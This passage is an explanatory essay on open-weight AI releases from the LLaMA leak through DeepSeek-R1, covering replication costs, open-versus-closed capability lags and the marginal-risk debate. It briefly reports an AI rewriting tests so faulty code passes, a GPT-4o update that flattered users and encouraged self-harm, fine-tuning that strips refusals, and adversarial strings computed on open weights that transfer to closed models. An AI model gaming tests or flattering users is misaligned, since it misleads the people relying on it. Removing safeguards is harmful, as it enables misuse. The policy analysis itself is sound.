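# Reactions to cheap open-weight replication of frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

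## Open-weight models and the releases from LLaMA to DeepSeek

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. In early 2023 the strongest language models ran almost entirely on the computers of the companies that had built them. OpenAI let the public use ChatGPT but not download it, and Google had not released its PaLM model at all. Two years later anyone with enough hardware could download and run R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.

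Researchers, grant-makers and governments had to decide whether this change would give criminals and hostile states tools that companies had kept under supervision, and whether anyone could still do much about it. Much of that argument depends on the difference between using a model and possessing it.

### What a download hands over

A language model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers used in it. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with real text and adjusting the numbers slightly, across a trillion or more word fragments. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's model of that name, reports that the largest version, with 65 billion weights, took about 21 days to train on 2,048 specialised chips. At two bytes each, those weights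 take up around 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and anyone with a copy can use the model without repeating the training.

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, either a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests. The weights stay with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this arrangement lets the developer do: monitor use, limit how fast a customer sends requests, cut customers off, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The developer can also keep improving the safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and account checks intended to stop harmful use. The developer has none of these powers over a copy on someone else's machine.

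Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. A hospital might do this with medical notes, or speakers of a minority language with their own texts, without sending private data to anyone. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on examples of compliance can undo the refusals. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because the downloader can choose not to run them. A downloader can also quantize the model (store its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware), build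 it into an automated agent with access to other software, and pass the result on.

Models can be open to different degrees. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that runs from models outsiders cannot access to models released with their weights, code and training data. Only models at the fully open end are open source in the usual sense. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come without their training code, so they are open-weight but not, strictly speaking, open source, though newspapers and Meta itself have often called them that. Closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the safeguards, but a developer who notices one can patch it for every user at once.

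### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

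Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers. It does little against someone who kept a copy or knows where to find another upload. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes, such as putting hidden marks in a model's output, or monitoring abuse on comparable closed services and guessing that open models are abused in similar ways. These methods catch some kinds of misuse but miss most of the activity.

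Defenders of open release accept that it is irreversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, found existing research too thin to show how much danger open models add, but it also described the release of weights as irreversible. The paper slightly qualified the advantage of closed models, saying their developers can block malicious users "in theory", and a company does have to notice the abuse before it can act.

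### Misuse, misalignment and proliferation

Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, such as a fraudster having a model write ten thousand convincing fake bank letters. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that neither its developers nor its users intended. For example, a programmer might ask a system to fix software that keeps failing its tests, and the system might rewrite the tests so that the faulty software passes, though nobody meant any harm. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to actors whom its first developers or governments do not control, as when a model that Meta had reserved for approved researchers appeared on an anonymous message board.

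Proliferation can cause harm indirectly, by increasing the number of people who could misuse a model or might run a misaligned one without precautions. How much that matters depends on what those people could do already. Researchers use two terms for this comparison. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. If a fraudster could get equally good scam letters from an online template, the model gave him little uplift.

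In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues named proliferation as one of three regulatory problems that set frontier models, the most capable of their day, apart. They thought open release was often a public good, but wanted developers to withhold potentially dangerous frontier capabilities until they knew how to deploy them safely. They noted that models could also spread through theft, even before the developer deployed them. When they wrote, they already had a recent example of how quickly weights can spread.

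### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues trained them only on publicly available data and for longer than was usual for models of their size, reasoning that a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. The 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics chip.

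The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* (2023) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk that people would mass-produce false messages, and then kept the weights of GPT-3 private, offering the model only through its own service. Meta tried a middle course with LLaMA. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a noncommercial research licence, with access granted case by case to people in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Applicants filled in a form, and Meta sent those it approved a link to the files.

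On Friday 3 March, one week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the incident as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

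The most detailed account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn and who gave an interview to the technology site The Verge on 6 March. He started downloading the torrent, found it slow, and looked through the pieces he already had. One contained a working download link, which he took to be the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He used it to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone, and Meta shut off the link within two hours, at about two in the morning his time. Ninety minutes later, he had copied everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model from there.

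Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Presser inferred from the link that it was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and thought Meta could find the person by checking the link against its list. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. The company sent takedown notices, and some copies went offline. On 20 March it also filed a copyright complaint with the code-sharing site GitHub about a script that downloaded LLaMA from a mirror. GitHub removed the script the next day.

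If Presser's inference is right, the scheme failed because of a weakness it had always had. Meta vetted people before giving them the model, but then depended on every recipient to keep to the licence indefinitely, and one breach was enough for a leak. The Decoder repeated complaints that Meta had approved applicants without asking much, but it took them from Reddit comments, which are weak evidence. Stricter checks might have made a leak less likely, but they would not have helped contain one. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considered the outcome worse than either full openness or full closure, because most of the public still lacked ready access while the model was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Guzman (2023) reported that week, in *Meta’s large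 language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, that Meta said it would not give up its open research practices.

### The releases that followed

The leaked files were awkward to use at first. Presser found that the default settings in Meta's code produced rambling repetition until he changed them, and when given a question, LLaMA continued the text instead of answering as ChatGPT would. He guessed that somebody would turn it into a private ChatGPT within a year or two. A first approximation came a week later, on 13 March, when researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written for them. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Vicuna, from a group of American universities, followed at the end of the month and used conversations with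 ChatGPT that users had shared online. Meanwhile Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, had written llama.cpp, which ran quantized versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

Meta's terms covered academics, so the university teams did not need the leak. Hobbyists who wanted to run or extend their work mostly did.

| Date | Release | Developer | Terms of access | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
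| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | By application, for noncommercial research; on 4chan by 3 March | Put a model of GPT-3's class into public hands |
| 10 March 2023 | llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov | Free software, without weights | Ran LLaMA on home computers |
| 13 March 2023 | Alpaca | Stanford University | Noncommercial research | Made LLaMA follow instructions, at small expense |
| 30 March 2023 | Vicuna | LMSYS, a university group | Noncommercial | Brought LLaMA closer to ChatGPT in conversation |
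| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Commercial use, under a use policy | Ended Meta's case-by-case vetting |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI, France | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence | Showed that a small European firm could compete |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Commercial use, under a use policy | Meta's bid to match the best closed models |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | Commercial use, with some restrictions | Base model for R1; drew attention for its low reported training cost |
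| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | MIT, a permissive licence | Open-weight reasoning model comparable to o1 |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 |

Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after two US senators wrote to the company about the leak, and this time it licensed the weights for business use as well as research. Mistral went further with Mixtral, posting a torrent link itself before announcing the model. With Llama 3.1, Meta changed its licence to let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models, which permitted distillation. DeepSeek's R1 was a reasoning model, a newer type that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek released it with six smaller models, distilled from R1 and based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so that people without a rack of expensive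 chips could run something similar.

Discussions of this history often conflate leaks, deliberate releases and replication by rivals. In a leak, the weights get out against the developer's wishes, and better security or fewer recipients might have prevented it. LLaMA is the only such case in the table. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A deliberate release, such as Llama 2 or Mixtral, is a decision that a government or a worried board could in principle change. The first developer does not control whether a rival replicates its model's capabilities. OpenAI never lost the weights of o1, but DeepSeek trained its own model with comparable capabilities and released the weights. OpenAI has complained that DeepSeek learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models.

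LLaMA involved replication, deliberate release and a leak, which may be why people confuse the three. Meta matched GPT-3 on most benchmarks with a far smaller model, shared the weights with selected outsiders, and then lost control of them. Perfect secrecy at Meta would have prevented the leak, but it would not have kept GPT-3's capabilities exclusive to OpenAI, because Meta already had them.

Bengio and colleagues judged that by early 2026 Chinese developers had become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used benchmark. OpenAI returned to open release the same month with gpt-oss.

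## Measurements of replication cost and of the gap to closed models

Stanford's researchers spent less than $600 on Alpaca, but they started from a model that Meta had already trained. DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for training V3 covered only the final training run. Many people still read these figures as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. How alarming they found the spread of AI in 2023 or 2025 depended a good deal on what they thought the figures covered.

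### Copies for a few hundred dollars

The Stanford team produced Alpaca's 52,000 training examples by showing OpenAI's text-davinci-003 samples from a set of 175 human-written examples and having it write more like them. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university centre behind the project, said that using OpenAI's service cost less than $500. Fine-tuning cost less than $100 more, according to the news site Futurism. In a preliminary evaluation with single questions, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) found that the model behaved much like text-davinci-003, though The Decoder noted that it made things up more often. The total of under $600 excludes what Meta had spent on LLaMA and what OpenAI had spent on text-davinci-003.

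Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, concluded from projects like this one that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. He made the argument in a memo he circulated inside Google in April 2023. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, where Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced it as one employee's opinion, with which they disagreed. Fortune (2023) later identified Sernau as the author.

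Sernau's technical argument relied on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in the large tables that hold a model's weights, whereas LoRA keeps each table fixed and learns a correction, stored as the product of two much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, two tables of 4,096 by 8 together hold only about 65,000. Sernau put the cost of such an update at around $100 for the most popular model sizes. Because people could share and stack these corrections, he expected many small improvements to overtake the slow retraining of giant models.

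Sernau listed training costs of $300 for Vicuna and $100 each for two similar models, GPT4All and Koala. In a test run by Koala's developers, people preferred Koala's answers to ChatGPT's, or had no preference, more than half the time. Sernau concluded that Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined whether those ratings measured ability. They cited the memo as an example of the belief they wanted to test. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated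 roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On tests with known answers, however, broad imitation did not improve factual knowledge, coding or performance on exam questions, and adding more imitation data sometimes lowered scores. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. Raters without the relevant expertise could easily miss the errors, and the researchers had already removed coding prompts because such raters could not judge them.

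Imitation did work when the target was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in one test of factual knowledge, and a LLaMA model fine-tuned on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. A larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) helped far more than extra imitation data. The team reasoned that ChatGPT's breadth came from its original training, and that imitation data about a thousandth the size could not replace it. They expected imitation to save work for a developer who already had a strong base model, but their own largest model had 13 billion weights, so they could not test how much work it would save.

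Open developers eventually matched GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, by building stronger base models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, until Llama 3.1 405B, more than a year later. Meta trained that model from scratch, at far greater cost than anything on Sernau's list.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

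DeepSeek also trained V3 from scratch, so its cost is a better measure of replication than Alpaca's. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) and prices each hour at $2, an assumed rental price for the Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
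| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its weights to process each word fragment, about 37 billion out of 671 billion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama 3.1 took eleven times as many GPU-hours, but it also uses all 405 billion of its weights for each fragment, eleven times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. Most of V3's saving in GPU-hours therefore seems to come from its mixture-of-experts design, which other developers could also use.

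A rough calculation supports the reported hours. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per word fragment, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion fragments, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar estimate from general formulas, reaching 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It priced them at only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper chip time. The agreement makes the hours plausible for a model of this kind, but it cannot confirm that DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, because nobody can count them from the finished weights.

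As DeepSeek acknowledged, the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove part of a design to see how much it matters. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks in the final run, but any attempts abandoned before it would be part of that excluded research. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the final stage of V3's training.

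The figure is also based on renting the chips. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, repeated reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation. He estimated that they had cost about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the headline figure. At the same average price, even the 2,048 chips in V3's training cluster would have cost about $41 million to buy. A newcomer can't ignore that expense, though a company that already owns a cluster reasonably can when it decides whether to train one more model.

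In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost only about $294,000. This figure again covers only chip time and assumes that the developer already has V3. Together, the V3 and R1 figures come to about $5.9 million, which excludes the cost of failed runs, staff and setting up a cluster.

### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

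Amodei accepted DeepSeek's number but denied that it showed a break with the past. He wrote that American companies had not spent billions on comparable models, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared with V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

His calculation uses the idea of a scaling curve, which relates what a developer spends on training to how well the model performs. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips shift the curve, so that 40% might cost $5 million instead of $10 million. He then reasoned as follows:

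1. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so a new model of the same quality should cost a third to a quarter as much.
2. V3 was worse than Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve. Matching V3 should therefore cost about half as much as matching them.
3. Multiplying the two, 4 × 2 = 8. A model as good as V3 that cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier would be exactly on trend.

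On Amodei's trend, DeepSeek-V3 would be about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet. V3's reported cost was $5.576 million, so it was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. At a Sonnet cost of $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and fell short of the trend. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The second half of that judgement is less well supported than the first. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and Amodei himself said the two models were seven to ten months apart. At fourfold a year, costs would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling this to account for V3's weaker performance gives 4.5 to 6.3, so V3 would be on trend if it cost 5.4 times less than Sonnet and ahead of trend if it cost eight times less. Amodei's argument that V3 was no great break from the trend still holds after this correction,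 but whether DeepSeek was slightly ahead or slightly behind depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which he declined to give.

Outsiders cannot check most of the other inputs either. They can download V3 to verify its size, but Amodei noted that they cannot verify how much text it was trained on. The fourfold annual fall in cost was his guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, but it covered only better algorithms, not hardware or engineering. The best public support he offered was that Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, scored higher on almost every benchmark and cost customers about a tenth as much. That works out at more than sixfold a year, but prices also reflect competition and profit margins. The factor of two for V3's quality was a judgement that he thought generous to DeepSeek. He also ran a competitor and was writing in defence of American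 export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

Still, I think his argument is broadly right, and it matters for proliferation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* likewise found nothing in V3 that departed from the known relation between computing and training cost. If costs fall steadily, somebody will soon reproduce any given capability cheaply, with or without DeepSeek. Frontier developers meanwhile spend their savings on better models, so the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't fall as replication gets cheaper.

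### What 800,000 examples carried over

DeepSeek released R1's weights and also showed how to pass the model's reasoning on to other models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the procedure that month in his newsletter, *Import AI 397*. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a small number of long worked solutions. It then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The resulting model wrote solutions to many more problems. DeepSeek combined these with examples of writing and other general tasks, then fine-tuned V3 again on the combined set of about 800,000 samples.

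DeepSeek made the smaller models it released alongside R1 by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on the same samples. Two of them, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, came close to OpenAI's o1-mini on competitive programming problems and beat it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Neither had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

Clark wrote in a headline that DeepSeek "means AI proliferation is guaranteed". He argued that R1 made two ways of containing reasoning models much less useful. Until then, a government or company could restrict the chips needed to train these models. It also had to keep the models' written reasoning private, as OpenAI did with o1, because a rival could train on it. After R1's release, anyone could run the model, collect its reasoning and train another model on it, or follow DeepSeek's published method and generate new samples.

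Clark was right about capabilities at R1's level, though he noted that the recipient needs a "sufficiently powerful base model". The good results he reported were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Amodei also described the gains from this kind of training as greatest on objectively measurable tasks. There is less reason to think that 800,000 samples can supply knowledge that a base model lacks. V3 trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of factual knowledge in English, even though its final training had drawn on an R1-series model.

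This fits what Gudibande and colleagues found two years earlier. Their small models learned one kind of task from ChatGPT's answers but did not acquire its general ability. DeepSeek had better training data, since its samples included the reasoning as well as the answer, and it started with much better models to train.

Those student models were expensive to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model of the same family, which is nearly half of what DeepSeek used for V3. A graduate student can add reasoning to such a model because Alibaba has already paid for the earlier training and published the weights.

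The spread of later capabilities depended on whether well-funded developers would keep building strong base models and giving them away. Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", when a small amount of reinforcement learning produced large gains. He expected the number of companies able to make good reasoning models to shrink quickly as spending on that stage grew to hundreds of millions of dollars. By May 2026 this had not happened. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released open-weight reasoning models well beyond R1, though these took more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times V3's total.

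### The allegation that DeepSeek copied

OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which, if true, would make DeepSeek's work less independent. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes distillation only from its own R1 series. Amodei took no position on the complaint and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument. Outsiders can't determine the truth by inspecting the weights, partly because ChatGPT's answers are widespread on the internet and may enter anyone's training data by accident.

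If OpenAI is right that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, DeepSeek's published costs also omit the large sum OpenAI spent developing those models. Open developers would also be relying on closed models to stay close behind them, and might fall further behind if closed developers cut off access. But copying alone could hardly explain V3. Judging by experiments in 2023, training a weak base model on ChatGPT's answers would have produced a model that sounded like ChatGPT but knew much less.

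Cutting off access is also hard. Vicuna's developers used shared conversations and never had to query OpenAI's service. When Alpaca came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, said in remarks quoted by The Decoder that if OpenAI legally stopped companies from selling imitations, people would put the copies on BitTorrent.

### How many months open models lag behind

In January 2025, Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He compared training dates rather than release dates and relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests. Comparing reasoning models gives a shorter lag. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, the first publicly available version of o1, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML.

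Later estimates come from organisations that test many models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skills useful in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested both general and cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a separate cyber estimate from October 2026.

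| Source and date | Open-weight models | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | General performance, by date of training | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities index | 3 months on average |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capabilities | About 8 months |
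| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available, January to May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capabilities; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It repeated the comparison many times with resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the time. Under this lenient rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly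 higher.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 on 18 November 2025). By score alone, K2.6 had caught up with the frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. But the estimates are uncertain by several points, and the lenient rule can treat K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

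The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular cyber skill. In simulated company networks, where a model had to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gave the second result less weight because it had fewer networks than tasks. The personal site *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used another general index and put the same model 3.4 months behind.

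AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's average lag grew from three months to four. These results are compatible because AISI tested cyber skill, which is only one part of general capability, and the two organisations measured the lag differently. Together, they make it hard to say whether open models as a whole were catching up or falling behind.

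The open models were clearly cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. Capable models take longer to become available for home use. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

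Each of these lags is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, and the next match may take more or less time. AISI warned against assuming that open developers would reproduce the large jump in cyber ability it had seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thought its four-month figure might be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't prepare for. Companies with closed models also hold back some of their best ones, and the index doesn't include models that nobody outside the company has tested.

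## Arguments about publishing weights and the marginal-risk test

When open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a developer about to publish weights can usually point to a closed model with similar capabilities. Two papers shaped the debate over whether that makes publication harmless. In September 2023, a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued that developers should withhold the weights of some models they were likely to build soon. In February 2024, a group led from Princeton and Stanford objected that most existing studies had not shown how much danger open release added.

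### The case for holding weights back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accepted that openness had so far done far more good than harm. They worried about later models that might help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. They thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point. They also avoided the term "frontier model" because the frontier moves, and a model that is no longer among the best can still be dangerous.

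Much of their case concerns what malicious people can do with a downloaded model. Deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Weights can also help people attack other companies' models. Researchers had used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on three closed models, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

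Cost would not stop many attackers either. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model had cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, whereas anyone could run it on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Someone looking for one serious flaw in a power company's software might not need to run it for many hours.

Programmers have traditionally argued that publishing code makes it safer, because more people can find the faults and fix them. Seger and colleagues tested this argument with questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. They asked whether attackers would have got the information anyway, how many people would work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and whether it would reach everyone who needs it. For ordinary software, the answers tend to favour publication, because attackers find many flaws by themselves, a patch usually removes the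 flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. With a large AI model, researchers often can't locate the source of a fault, and their repairs tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues concluded that publishing powerful models would probably help attackers more than defenders, but they called this tentative, since the balance varies with the model and its use.

Publishing a model can also spread faults without anyone meaning harm. Other developers build the model into their products, along with its biases and weaknesses, and they may not want a corrected version. Unlike a web browser's security update, which protects the person who installs it, a safety update for an AI model often removes a capability. An artist who uses an image generator to make nudes, for example, has a good reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues thought this made the inability to undo a release more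 serious.

Seger and colleagues argued that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways. Independently chosen auditors could download the weights privately or use a special research service. Developers could also have professional testers attack a model before launch, release it in stages, and pay people who report safety problems. To spread control over AI more widely, the researchers suggested democratic oversight of development decisions. They admitted that these substitutes had shortcomings. An auditor would still need somebody's permission, and a hospital that can't send records to an outside company would gain little from a research service. They also doubted that all companies would adopt such measures voluntarily, so they wanted governments to be able to enforce them through liability law, licensing and fines.

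### Five properties and six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, listed five distinctive properties of open models: wider access, freer customisation, use on people's own machines, no way to recall the model and no way for the developer to monitor its use. Seger and colleagues had based their case on much the same properties, and Kapoor's group pointed out that the benefits of open models come from them too.

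Kapoor and colleagues described the benefits of open weights and their limits. Open weights let people outside a few companies decide what a model may say. Businesses can adapt a model to private data, although open developers don't get the user conversations that closed developers use to improve their products. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, when a company might have retired a closed model, but tracing a bias to its source also requires the training data. Outsiders can examine the model, though not the labour practices behind it. Competition among companies that build products on models should increase, but the chip market would stay concentrated. Kapoor and colleagues conceded that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented.

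Their main contribution was a test of marginal risk. It treats each kind of misuse separately and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
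5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever open models add.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They meant that none of the six was enough to show an increase in risk, not that the six were wrong. A researcher might find, for example, that an open model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. If the same information is on Wikipedia, the finding doesn't show that the model made anyone more dangerous.

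### Two cases with different answers

Kapoor and colleagues applied the whole test to two kinds of misuse, using what they knew in early 2024. One was the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that hackers exploit. The other was using digital tools to turn pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent.

| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities | Making non-consensual intimate images |
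|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated search tools, and need only one flaw | People have long used Photoshop; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
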